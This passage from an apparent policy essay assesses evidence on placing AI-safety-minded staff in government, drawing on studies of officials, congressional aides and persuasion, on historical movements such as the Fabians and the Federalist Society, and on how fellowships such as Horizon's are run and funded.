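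In their 2021 working paper, Spenkuch and colleagues put the extra overrun at 8% of the average overrun, which is much less than 8% of the contract. If contracts typically ran 10% over budget, for example, those under a misaligned officer would run about 10.8% over. The researchers think the most likely cause is morale, because officers who disagree with the government are less motivated to pursue their agency's mission. Kellogg Insight's *Civil Servants Often Work for Administrations They Disagree with Politically* describes this as a possible hidden drawback of a system whose benefits are well documented, since protection from dismissal also keeps experienced officials in place.

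The two halves of the study have conflicting implications for placement. Unlike most appointees, a safety-minded career official can outlast an unsympathetic government, but may work less well under it. At a testing centre, for example, a discouraged official might run the required tests but never propose a better one. The same people should do better work under a government that shares their concern.

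Party is only a rough guide to how a safety-minded official would react. A Republican who worries about AI might be content with a Republican president on everything except AI policy. Someone who took a post specifically to work on AI safety might mind that disagreement more than a procurement officer minds the president's party. The records also end in 2019, so they don't cover whether career officials remained as secure under later governments.

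### Aides who change offices

Congressional aides are much more like the people AI fellowships place. House members who share senior staff tend to behave alike, but this may be because similar members hire the same people. Montgomery and Nyhan, in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2017), adjusted for observable differences between offices, but members may also choose staff for reasons no dataset records.

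Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, dealt with part of this problem by following aides over time. If an aide leaves office A for office B, and A's output falls while B's rises, the aide was probably productive. They applied this reasoning to about 2,800 House aides who changed offices between 2016 and 2022, using the equation:

**Bills from an office in a quarter = the sum of its aides' contributions + the office's own contribution + an effect of the date + chance**

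"Bills" here means those the member sponsored or co-sponsored from the start. The office's own contribution includes the member's ability and anything else that stays with the office, such as a committee chairmanship.

On this measure, aides accounted for roughly 40% of the gap between offices that produced many bills and those that produced few. The estimate was 49% with the simplest method, 37% with another, and about 65% when Kao and Ji included aides who never changed offices. The share was also about 40% for bills that became law, but only 20 to 25% for bills getting out of committee or passing the House, where committee staff and party leaders do more of the work.

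Aides mostly move to get promoted, so their moves were not random. An ambitious aide might, for instance, choose an office that was already improving. Kao and Ji looked for signs of this and found no unusual trend before an aide arrived. Output changed in the same quarter as the move.

Several of their findings bear directly on how a fellowship should work:

- The median aide had almost no effect on the number of bills, partly because most aides answer the phone, deal with the press or help constituents. A few had as much effect as a member of Congress. A programme with 20 fellows could easily have none of these exceptional people.
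- An aide's effect disappeared in the quarter the aide left. Any law already passed would remain, but the office did not go on producing more bills. This is discouraging for fellowships of a year or two if they are supposed to change how an office works.
- Aides contributed less to legislation after promotion to chief of staff, a job that includes running the office. Kao and Ji also found no clear gain from experience. People who accept a junior job now for the sake of influence later may find that the junior job was the better place to write laws.
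- Good aides added most when they worked for effective members. A capable fellow in a weak office may achieve little.

Offices also seem to hire well without outside help. Kao and Ji simulated about 10 million swaps of legislative aides between pairs of offices and found only 897 that would have left at least one office better off and neither worse off. This suggests that moving existing aides around would gain little. A fellowship can instead bring in a specialist who would not otherwise have applied, or pay for a post the office could not afford.

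More staff can help regardless of who they are. In 1995 the House abolished its legislative service organisations, which took staff away from some members but not others. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* uses this change to estimate how the loss affected the members who had led those organisations. A study of this kind cannot separate the value of an aide's judgement from the value of extra labour, and a fellow who costs the office nothing provides both.

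Kao and Ji also estimated how much aides influence a bill's political content, which the number of bills doesn't measure. Members accounted for about 70% of the left-right differences between offices, and for essentially all of the differences between offices of the same party. If anything, aides made bills more moderate. On a second scale, which captures disagreements that cut across the left-right divide, aides accounted for 78% of the differences.

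This is the most encouraging result for supporters of placement, because legislators from both parties have taken up AI safety and it may be one of the issues on which aides have more discretion. It is also one of the weaker results, because political scientists find the second scale hard to interpret, and Kao and Ji had to assume that whoever contributes most to writing bills has the most control over their content. An aide who helps write many bills may still be following instructions on all of them.

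Aides have freedom, but when Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed senior aides, they found that the aides lacked a good sense of what voters want. Kao and Ji estimated that members' politics closely tracked their districts' 2016 vote for Donald Trump, while aides' politics hardly did.

### Changing the minds of people already in office

If officials never changed their minds, choosing who holds office would be the only way to influence their positions. Keith Poole, a political scientist who studies voting records, found some support for this premise in Congress. He concluded in *Changing minds?* (2007) that members adopt a consistent ideological position once elected and keep it, so new positions arrive mostly with new members.

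However, Poole measured where members stand across all their votes, so a senator could change position on AI testing without moving noticeably on that scale. Poole's 2003 talk, also called *Changing Minds?*, gives the sugar programme and the 1964 Civil Rights Act as examples of votes that one left-right dimension does not capture. His evidence also comes from ordinary political life, where members rarely shift, and it does not show whether they would shift if somebody gave them good new information.

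In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment on how new information affects officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one part, mayors and other officials could pay to learn the results of policy evaluations. Many were willing to pay, they valued large studies more than small ones, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings.

In the other part, the researchers invited mayors to a session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, held at a national convention. Officials heard a presentation and took home a short printed summary. This made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Columbia Business School reports a 33% relative increase, measured 15 to 24 months later, which implies that uptake rose from about 30% to about 40%.

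That is a large effect for one meeting. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, and few people have a reason to oppose them. A mayor who had never heard of them could adopt them without giving up any previous belief. Mandatory testing of AI models, however, would impose costs on powerful companies, and many legislators have already heard from those companies. Some technical choices inside a testing centre are more like the letters, and a clear briefing might influence those as much as a new employee would.

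Judges are a harder case because they have usually spent decades forming their views. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of US federal judges took an intensive economics course at the Manne Economics Institute, part of the early law and economics movement. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compares the same judges' decisions before and after the course, using published appeals court opinions and a million criminal sentences.

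After the course, judges used more economic language and made more conservative decisions in cases about economics. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favoured looser enforcement of competition law, and gave more and longer prison sentences. The judges chose to attend, so this was not an experiment, and some may have signed up when their views were already changing. But the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds, and Ash and colleagues point out that it was regularly oversubscribed and admitted people in the order they applied. That makes it less likely that the judges who attended were about to change anyway.

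In a 2017 draft, since superseded, Ash and colleagues estimated the course's effect on sentences at 20%, or ten months, after a Supreme Court ruling gave judges more discretion. This fits the Indian model's emphasis on freedom to decide, because a change of mind has little effect on a sentence that the rules have already fixed. The draft also reported that attendance predicted some kinds of decision better than a judge's political party did. If that is right, a course for sitting judges made more difference to those decisions than choosing judges from the other party would have.

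Persuasion worked on mayors who lacked a piece of information and on judges who gave a course their sustained attention, so the claim that senior people are too set in their ways to persuade is too strong. Supporters of placement can fairly answer that a busy senator will seldom sit through a course on AI, while an aide in the senator's office can keep explaining the subject for a year. In that case, much of the aide's work is persuasion, and the advantage of placement is access to the senator.

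### From villages and courtrooms to an AI fellow

None of the studies in the table tests AI safety placement, and most concern people with far more authority than a fellow.

| Study | Who was changed, and how | Effect | How close to a junior AI fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and Duflo | Village council heads; arbitrary reservation of posts for women | 9.1 more water facilities in West Bengal (62%), 2.6 more in Rajasthan (56%) | Distant: elected heads with budgets |
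| Jones and Olken | National leaders; deaths in office | 1.5 points of growth a year per standard deviation of leader quality; nothing detectable in democracies | Very distant |
| Lee and colleagues | US House members; near-tied elections | Policy depended on who won; electoral strength had no effect on votes | Distant: the fellow's employer |
| Spenkuch and colleagues | Nobody replaced; procurement officers found themselves under a new president | Overruns 8% above the average overrun when officer and president disagreed | Fairly close for career officials, less so for fellows |
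| Montgomery and Nyhan | House aides; exchanges of staff between offices | Members who shared staff were more alike in productivity and policy | Close |
| Kao and Ji | House aides; moves between offices | About 40% of the gap in bills between offices; the median aide near zero | Closest, though the aides were on the House payroll |
| Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues | Nobody; survey of senior aides | Aides misjudged constituents on all five issues | Close, but more senior |
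| Hjort and colleagues | Brazilian mayors' beliefs; a research briefing | 10 points more likely to adopt a simple policy | Tests the alternative, persuasion |
| Ash and colleagues | US federal judges' beliefs; an economics course | More conservative economic rulings and longer sentences | Tests the alternative, persuasion |
| *Changing minds?* | Nobody; voting records in Congress | Members kept a consistent position | Concerns the fellow's employer |

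In percentage terms, changing the village head had a bigger effect than briefing the mayor. This comparison is limited evidence, because building wells is different from sending letters and a briefing costs very little. A foundation choosing between fellowships and briefings would need to know what each achieves per dollar on the same decision. None of these studies measures that, and none tests whether the same advice has more effect from an insider than from an outsider, which matters most for a fellow.

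A fellow's influence, like a village head's, depends on freedom to decide and on how different the person is from the likely alternative, but both are smaller for a fellow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fellow would always favour testing a model before release, while the likely alternative would favour it half the time, a difference of 50 percentage points. If the fellow's preference counts for a fifth of the decision (α = 0.2), placement raises the chance of a better decision by 10 points, the figure in the earlier worked model. If it counts for a twentieth, the increase is 2.5 points, and with a 25% chance of backlash the strategy does more harm than good.

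The studies of aides do not estimate α directly, but they suggest it would be largest in a job that involves drafting for an effective member, on an issue where the parties have not yet taken sides. The procurement study is a further reason to look for an employer who agrees with the fellow. But such an employer may have hired a similar person anyway, so fellows will not always make the most difference in the offices where they would work best.

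A fellowship with more good applicants than places could test some of this by using a lottery to choose among the applicants or among willing offices. The trial would need to be large. In Kao and Ji's data, an office produced about 16 bills a quarter, with a standard deviation of 19, and the average aide contributed 1.4. If 20 offices received a fellow and 20 did not, chance alone would typically make the groups' averages differ by about 6 bills in any one quarter. Following the offices for longer and adjusting for their past output would reduce the noise, but a count of bills would still miss a fellow's influence on a single clause about AI testing. To detect that, researchers would have to compare drafts and interview the people who wrote them.

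## Earlier movements that placed their people

Until a funder runs such a trial, most evidence about placement as a long-term strategy comes from history. Socialists in Victorian London, conservative lawyers in the United States, free-market economists and nuclear strategists all got their people into posts with power over policy, and policy then moved toward their views. In each case, though, something else was also pushing policy in that direction.

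### The Fabians inside the Liberal Party

The Fabian Society, which began in London in 1884, hoped to bring in socialism gradually through ordinary laws and good administration. It was tiny and had no party of its own, so its members joined other organisations, mainly Liberal ones, and promoted Fabian proposals from inside, a practice they called "permeation".

The playwright Bernard Shaw later described how the Fabians could influence the Liberal Party. By his account, he walked into a Liberal association in St Pancras and demanded a place on its executive, which the astonished members gave him immediately. He then moved a series of resolutions written by Sidney Webb, a clerk in the Colonial Office, at a meeting of fewer than 20 people. He didn't read most of them aloud, and the local parliamentary candidate seconded them. That night a friendly newspaper received a report praising a speech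 the candidate had supposedly made. In 1891 the Liberals' national federation adopted a programme of social reform, as the Fabians had been urging. Shaw may have embellished his story, and the Fabians themselves admitted that nobody could say how much of the programme they were responsible for.

The Fabians had clearer results in local government. Six of them won seats on the London County Council in 1892. Webb, who gave up his civil service job to sit there, chaired the council's Technical Education Board for eight years and used its budget to help open secondary and university education to working-class Londoners. But the Progressive Party had run the council since 1889, and if Webb had lost his election, another Progressive would probably have chaired the board.

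The leading Fabians never agreed on what permeation was for. According to *Varieties of Permeation*, by the historian Mark Bevir, Webb took it to mean giving expert advice to the political elite, while Shaw took it to mean luring Radicals out of the Liberal Party to form an independent party for workers.

Events supported Shaw's version. The Liberals returned to office in 1892, and the next year a minister promised that the government would be a model employer. Some Fabians who knew the departments from the inside checked them one by one and found that hardly any had done anything about it. In November 1893 Shaw and Webb published an attack on the government in which they told workers to abandon the Liberals, raise £30,000 and put up 50 candidates of their own.

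The break led a few distinguished members to resign, including a senior journalist at the *Daily Chronicle*, and the paper became bitterly hostile. In 1895 the Conservatives won power. The Fabians had few contacts in that party, and most Conservatives wanted nothing to do with their proposals, so permeation largely stopped. The society turned to education, and Webb used part of a bequest of nearly £10,000 to start the London School of Economics.

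In 1900 trade unions and socialist societies, including the Fabians, formed the committee that became the Labour Party. The party won about 30 seats in 1906. In 1923 more than 20 Fabians entered Parliament, according to the Fabian Society's *The future of the left since 1884*. Historians have long disputed how far the Fabians prepared the way for Labour. Shaw and Webb had called for such a party, but the unions supplied most of the money and votes, and many joined only after a 1901 court ruling made unions liable for the cost of strikes.

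### Conservative lawyers and the courts

The American conservative legal movement is the example of successful placement that people cite most often. Its best-known history is *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles, which Muehlhauser (2017) summarised for Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*.

In Teles's account, the movement began badly. By the 1970s liberals dominated the law schools, legal aid and the main professional association. Conservative donors responded by funding regional law firms, but these depended on local businesses, which tended to abandon free-market principles when government intervention benefited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation, a conservative funder, that criticised almost everything the donors were doing. He told them to compete for students at universities,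 move most of their work to Washington, rely less on business and accept slow results. Many donors changed their approach.

The Federalist Society, which a group of conservative law students started in 1982, became the movement's main network. It organises debates and conferences, and has chapters in law schools across the country. *In Alito, GOP Reaps Harvest Planted in 1982* (Kirkpatrick, 2006) describes those chapters as a pipeline to prestigious judicial clerkships. At the same time, the Reagan administration was appointing like-minded judges to the lower federal courts, where later presidents could look for Supreme Court candidates. John Roberts and Samuel Alito both worked in Reagan's Justice Department as young lawyers. Kirkpatrick also reports that by the Clinton years, Federalist Society members and their allies dominated the membership and staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee,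 which blocked many of Clinton's nominees.

The movement's most famous failure was David Souter. President George H. W. Bush appointed him to the Supreme Court in 1990 to secure its conservative turn, but The New Republic's *David Souter Changed Supreme Court Nominations Forever* notes that nobody seemed to ask him whether he wanted that role. Within two years, Souter had helped write an opinion upholding the constitutional right to abortion, according to KEYT. He became a reliable member of the court's liberal bloc, and "No more Souters" became a conservative rallying cry, according to Howe's *David Souter, retired Supreme Court justice, dies at 85*.

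Bush's advisers had relied on personal assurances about Souter, who had written little on the disputed questions. The movement concluded that it needed to know much more about its candidates. John Sununu, Bush's former chief of staff, said in an interview quoted by Above the Law that disappointment over Souter was a major reason groups like the Federalist Society later compiled a list of judges for Donald Trump. He also mentioned Robert Bork, a conservative nominee the Senate had rejected in 1987.

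President George W. Bush stopped asking the American Bar Association to vet possible judges. Lowrey (2019) argues in *How The Federalist Society Conquered The Mainstream* that this gave outside groups an opening. In February 2005, before any Supreme Court seat had opened, a team that included a Federalist Society executive recruited lawyers to study the records of 18 potential nominees.

That October, Bush nominated Harriet Miers, his White House counsel, and told the public that he knew her heart. Confirmation Tales, a participant's account, explains that conservatives would no longer accept a president's "trust me" and preferred someone who had already been tested. Bush withdrew the nomination and chose Alito, who had been an appeals court judge for 15 years.

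This kind of vetting is hard to copy in a fellowship. A 26-year-old applicant has no record of rulings, and a selection panel may know little more about them than Bush knew about Souter. Conservatives thought Souter had let them down, but a judge is supposed to decide cases on their merits, so his appointment was not necessarily a failure. A programme that chooses people for their judgement has to accept that some will reach conclusions its funders dislike.

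The vetting seems to have identified judges who were more conservative. *Actors in the Judicial Process* cites a 2009 study by Scherer and Miller, who found that Federalist Society members on the appeals courts were more conservative than other judges nominated by Republicans. This doesn't show that the society changed anyone's views, because conservative lawyers may have been more likely to join. But membership can help a president identify the judges he wants even if it didn't change their views.

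In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, with the votes of three justices Trump had appointed. He could appoint them only because there were seats to fill while Republicans held both the presidency and the Senate. Evangelical groups such as Focus on the Family put pressure on senators, and businesses and wealthy foundations paid for much of the work. The lawyers had candidates ready but depended on a party whose voters already wanted different judges.

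The conservative legal movement also depended on the Republican Party's leader. Trump later broke with the Federalist Society's leaders, who had not supported his attempt to overturn the 2020 election, according to the ABA Journal's *Conservative faction pushes judge nominees who are 'even more bold'*. After the Supreme Court struck down his tariffs, some conservatives extended their old slogan to "No more Robertses. No more Barretts," according to The New Republic's *The Conservative Legal Movement's New Purity Tests*, a partisan article from the left. The article still shows that decades of careful selection had produced judges who would rule against the president who appointed them, and that this president wanted a different kind of judge.

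### Economists in finance ministries

The movement that placed people in the courts did so in one country under one constitution, but free-market economists reached senior posts in dozens of countries, so researchers can compare governments that had them with those that did not.

The movement behind many of them began as a minority among intellectuals. In 1947 the economist Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society, a discussion group for opponents of central planning. Muehlhauser describes Hayek's strategy as patiently cultivating academics, journalists and think-tank analysts instead of seeking quick political victories. In the 1970s many countries suffered high inflation and unemployment together, which the prevailing economic theory could not easily explain. In Kingdon's terms, this opened a policy window, and Hayek's allies had spent a quarter of a century preparing an alternative.

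Chile's free-market economists took an unusually direct route into office. From the 1950s, an exchange programme backed by the US government sent Chilean students to the University of Chicago, where many professors favoured free markets. After a military coup in 1973, General Augusto Pinochet put several of these graduates, known as the "Chicago Boys", in charge of economic policy. They cut tariffs and sold state companies without having to persuade an elected parliament, so their success is weak evidence of what they could have done in a democracy.

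Chwieroth (2007) made a more systematic test in *Neoliberal Economists and Capital Account Liberalization in Emerging Markets*, using data on about thirty emerging economies from the late 1970s to the late 1990s. Capital account liberalisation means removing controls on money that crosses a country's borders, so that foreigners can buy its shares and bonds and its citizens can invest abroad. Nobody had surveyed senior economic officials' opinions at the time, so he used their professional training as a sign of their beliefs. Governments were more likely to liberalise when economists with free-market training formed a coherent team at the top, even after he adjusted for rival explanations.

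One possibility in the earlier worked model was that anyone after the first person in post adds nothing. Chwieroth's result about teams suggests that the opposite can be true, perhaps because other ministers can't play a finance minister and a central bank governor off against each other when the two agree. If AI policy works the same way, a funder might do better to help several people into one agency than to spread them across the government.

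But governments, like members of Congress, tend to appoint people who already agree with them. A government that has decided to open its economy may also want a famous American university on its finance minister's CV to reassure foreign lenders. The economist then carries out a decision the government has already made, and Chwieroth's adjustments may not fully account for this.

Leiteritz's *Sustaining open capital accounts* compares Peru and Colombia. In the early 1990s both had well-placed economists and an elite convinced of free-market principles, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was pressing both to reform. Both opened their capital accounts, but Colombia soon brought back some controls while Peru stayed open. The economists could start the reform in both countries but could not make it last on their own. Leiteritz attributes the different outcomes to relations between the state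 and business, which had given each country its own idea of what a legitimate economic policy looked like.

Economists with excellent training, in the right posts, were more confident in the reform than the evidence justified. In 1997 foreign investors pulled their money out of several Asian economies that had recently opened up, and deep recessions followed. By 2012 the IMF, once a strong supporter of liberalisation, accepted that capital controls could sometimes be useful.

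Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for the movement's success may have been that its policies suited large companies and rich people, who could pay to spread them. A movement whose proposals would cost companies money is unlikely to get the same help.

### Scientists and nuclear arms control

No government had ever fought a nuclear war in which both sides had the bomb, so leaders in the 1950s had to rely on theories. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who shared beliefs about how the world works and what to do about it, supplied those theories and so helped to create nuclear arms control.

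The arms control community included physicists, economists and strategists from universities and the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. Its members assumed that both superpowers would keep their nuclear weapons, which earlier campaigners had wanted to abolish, and asked how to make war less likely anyway. By about 1960 they had worked out much of the answer.

Part of it ran against common sense, because it treated missile defences as dangerous. If each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first. But if one side builds a defence that can stop a weakened counter-attack, it might survive a war it starts. The other side then has reason to build more missiles, and in a crisis it may fire early for fear of losing the chance. An agreement to leave both countries open to attack could therefore make both safer.

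President John F. Kennedy brought several members of the community into government in 1961, including Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as his science adviser. Others alternated between universities and official posts or advised from outside, and some discussed the same ideas with Soviet scientists at the unofficial Pugwash conferences. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to explain the danger of missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who found it hard to see what was wrong with defending one's people. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. Adler traces the treaty back to the American experts' ideas.

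Other pressures also pushed the two countries towards an agreement. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and Americans who lived near the proposed sites objected to them. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles and had more reason to accept limits. President Richard Nixon wanted better relations with Moscow for several reasons, including the war in Vietnam. These pressures might have produced some agreement without the experts, but they explain less well why the two countries agreed to restrict defences, a step that only the theory made attractive.

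Placement and persuasion are especially hard to separate here. The experts needed access to presidents, but they also had a new idea that officials could learn and repeat after the experts left. Their record in office was mixed. John McNaughton, who had handled arms control at the Pentagon, later helped plan the bombing of North Vietnam. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

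### A fellowship without a programme

The four movements all knew roughly what they wanted their people to do. But the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government since 1973 without giving them a policy to promote. It began with seven fellows in Congress and later placed fellows in federal agencies too. More than 3,000 scientists and engineers have taken part, usually for a year or two. In Congress, scientific societies often pay the fellow, while the member or committee decides what the fellow works on. Today's AI fellowships have much the same format.

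The physicist Rush Holt, a fellow in the early 1980s, worked for a member of the House and was elected to the House himself in 1998. He served for 16 years and then became head of the AAAS. His career suggests what the fellowship can do, but he might well have entered politics without it. People who apply for a year in Washington are already interested in policy, so counting those who stay would overstate the fellowship's effect unless they were compared with similar applicants who weren't selected.

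The programme's neutrality makes its influence even harder to measure, because its fellows may work for members of Congress who vote against one another. Two decades of science fellows also did not prevent Congress from closing its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. But the fellowship has survived every change of government for more than 50 years. The Fabians lost most of their influence when the Liberals lost office, and the Federalist Society fell from favour when Trump turned against its leaders. An organisation with no party line has less to lose in an election, but it also has no agenda for a sympathetic government to adopt.

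### What AI safety funders looked for

Muehlhauser studied how young fields grow for Open Philanthropy, rather than placement specifically. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016. He mainly concluded that most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, professorships, conferences and research centres, had been tried before and often worked. Open Philanthropy later funded several of these in AI policy, including CSET and its own technology fellowships, though the methods were obvious enough that it might have done so without the historical research.

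Muehlhauser examined the case of bioethics most closely. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised moral questions that American doctors mostly preferred to avoid. Philosophers and theologians began to study these questions full-time, with money from the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, among others. When government commissions and courts took up the same questions in the 1970s and 1980s, the new bioethicists were the available experts, and they had a lasting influence on the law. Muehlhauser estimated that $10–20 million had played a major part in this.

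Bioethicists also took over the teaching of medical ethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. By 1984, 84% required one in the first two years, and instructors used the bioethicists' textbook because doctors had not written a competing one. This is a hopeful precedent for a funder of AI placement. It resembles the top row of the earlier table, in which a specialist takes a post that would otherwise go to someone with little interest in the subject.

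European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional bodies had never given up authority over medical ethics. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that the Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. In 2016, AI policy looked more like American medicine, but it may come to resemble Dutch medicine as companies, security agencies and political parties take up the subject.

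Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that had hardly grown. Cryonics is the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates of both sought press attention before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the established scientists in the nearest fields. Those scientists then excluded them. Muehlhauser was unsure whether this had mattered much, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Still, AI safety advocates who hope to work alongside government computer scientists could be excluded too if they behave the same way.

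Teles's lessons support placement less than the success he described might suggest. He warned against copying the Federalist Society's structure, which suited the particular weaknesses of conservatives at the time. He thought good funders had backed a range of projects, trusted people they knew well and accepted goals that were hard to measure. He also argued that the society helped staff government as a by-product. Lawyers came for the debates, just as judges had attended Henry Manne's economics courses because they found them stimulating. If Teles is right, a network that exists mainly to get people jobs may attract different people.

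Trusting people one knows well may work when a funder can judge character better than results, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice and favours applicants from familiar circles. The Horowitz report gave conservative donors a blunt account of what was going wrong.

Open Philanthropy also commissioned histories of the Pugwash conferences, of philanthropy against nuclear proliferation and of conservative giving to universities. *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended Adler's article because the arms controllers were "in many ways similar to the EA community". Both groups have worried about a catastrophe that has not happened and relied on abstract models of it. But many of the arms controllers were already eminent when Kennedy called on them, and some had worked on weapons for years, while few AI fellows arrive with that standing.

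### The trouble with learning from winners

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly by whether good sources existed, which tilts any such list towards success because people write books about movements that changed the world. He did include two disappointing fields. He was also open about having worked quickly, and had wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement.

An invented example shows how misleading a list of winners can be. Imagine 100 political movements, of which 80 place people in government and 20 do not. One in ten succeeds in each group, so there are eight successes with placement and two without. A historian who studies only the ten winners will find that 80% of them placed their people, which looks impressive. But the figure a funder needs is:

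**Effect of placement = chance of success with placement − chance of success without it**

Here the difference is 10% minus 10%, or zero. Counting the 72 movements that placed people and failed would have made this clear, but few historians have written about them.

The long delays make matters worse, because so much else can change between the first meeting and the victory.

| Movement | Organised start | Result often credited to it | Years | What else it needed |
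|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabians | 1884 | Labour wins about 30 seats, 1906 | 22 | Trade unions' money and votes |
| Conservative lawyers | 1982 | Supreme Court overturns *Roe v. Wade*, 2022 | 40 | Republican presidents and Senate majorities |
| Free-market economists | 1947 | Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan take office, 1979–81 | Over 30 | An economic crisis and support from business |
| Nuclear arms controllers | About 1960 | ABM Treaty, 1972 | 12 | A Soviet government willing to sign |

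These figures should discourage anyone who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made within ten years. The arms controllers were by far the quickest, but they were already established experts, and a president appointed them directly to senior posts rather than having them work their way up from junior ones.

The last column makes it hard to give placement the credit. Each movement had an ally with far more power than its own members, and the ally usually had its own reasons for wanting the same thing. Environmentalists had one of their greatest successes without much placement. In 1969 Congress passed a law that made federal agencies assess the environmental effects of major projects. Muehlhauser found that the big environmental groups had played almost no part in it. Senator Henry Jackson, a long-standing conservationist, had come up with the bill, and sympathetic courts later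 read its vague wording broadly. Jackson's role could be evidence that office-holders matter, but nobody had placed him in the Senate for that purpose.

A better history would start with a list of movements made before their outcomes were known, and follow all of them. Failing that, comparisons between places are more useful than single successes. American and European bioethicists faced similar medical advances, and Peruvian and Colombian economists held similar beliefs. In both comparisons, what the experts achieved depended heavily on whether another group, doctors in the first and business leaders in the second, had already taken charge of the same issues.

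## How placement is done and what the programmes report

The AI fellowships are too young to have a record like that of the economists or the conservative lawyers. Their organisers can describe a procedure and count the people who have gone through it. The procedure matters because much of the argument over placement is about who pays fellows and who instructs them. The counts measure less than they seem to, but donors and applicants rely on them.

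### From application to permanent job

Horizon's fellowship began as an answer to a hiring problem. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot was helping to recruit staff for CSET and came across many people who understood AI well but had never worked in policy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that hiring them was risky, so it was often easier to hire a policy specialist and teach that person the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy agreed to fund a trial fellowship and house it until he could set up a separate organisation. The 15 members of that trial, the 2022 Technology Policy Fellowship, were in effect Horizon's first class.

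Horizon now recruits through campus talks, a free careers website and university careers offices. Binghamton University, for example, has posted Horizon's call for applicants to the class that will start work in summer 2027. Applicants answer written questions, give references, have interviews and do a short paid work test. They must know their field of technology, which they can show through a job, research or serious private study, but they need no policy experience. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026.

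From January to March, the new fellows train part-time and online so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. At the end they spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of people who work on technology policy, which may help them as much as the lessons do. 80,000 Hours says it is not unusual for someone trying to enter a new field in Washington to have 20 to 30 informal coffees.

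Horizon's fellows choose which hosts to approach in April and May, rather than being assigned to one. During this period Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview practice. Each host decides whether to make an offer, and most fellows get several. Horizon therefore influences placements mainly by selecting the fellows and choosing which introductions to make.

Once the fellow starts work, Horizon pays the salary. The rates for 2027 are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. The senior level is new and is for people with about 12 years' experience or more. Each fellow also gets $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

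That reasoning fits Horizon's newest scheme less well. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a programme that sends experienced people to executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. Salaries start at $170,000, or $250,000 for senior fellows. The senior salary is well above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, so a senior fellow who wanted to stay in government would probably have to take a large pay cut. Horizon presents the scheme as a quick response to a shortage of expert staff, and keeps the regular fellowship for people changing careers.

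The host supervises and directs all of the fellow's work during the placement. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to obtain particular policies. Critics of its funding doubt that this is enough. Horizon has no formal authority to give fellows orders, but they will soon need another job, and Horizon helps them find one.

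A fellowship lasts six months for junior fellows and a year for everyone else. A second term is possible, and some fellows have spent it at a different host. Hosts don't promise to keep fellows after the fellowship ends. To keep one, a congressional office has to pay the salary from its own budget, and an agency usually has to put the fellow through the hiring process that the fellowship let them bypass.

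Horizon also helps people who want an ordinary job or an internship. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises nine months of part-time mentoring, news of unadvertised jobs and referrals to hiring managers. Participants can request up to $100,000, for example to cover living costs during an unpaid policy job. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's 2025 terms set the limit at $50,000 and excluded lobbying, campaign work and jobs at 501(c)(4) organisations, a kind of US non-profit that may lobby freely.

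### Who else runs fellowships

Only five of the 15 people in the 2022 class went into government. Open Philanthropy listed three in executive departments, two in the Senate and ten in think tanks. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Not all of them shared Open Philanthropy's worries. One went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on fairness in the technology that governments use. Several already had policy experience, including a former senior director of congressional and federal relations at the American Psychological Association and a lawyer who had worked on arms control at the State Department. The class cost Open Philanthropy $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some of the hosts.

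In 2024 TechCongress, best known for placing technologists in congressional offices, advertised a year-long fellowship that would send several experienced technologists to federal agencies to help carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. The fellowship was due to start in August or September. President Trump revoked the order the following January, less than halfway through the fellowship for anyone who had started on schedule.

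*Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) describes the 2025 round of the Federation of American Scientists' AI safety fellowship as six months of part-time work on policy memos, with mentoring and introductions to officials. The federation does not give its AI safety fellows a government post. One memo proposed a national centre for AI reliability and security, and another proposed federal grants to help state and local governments deal with AI.

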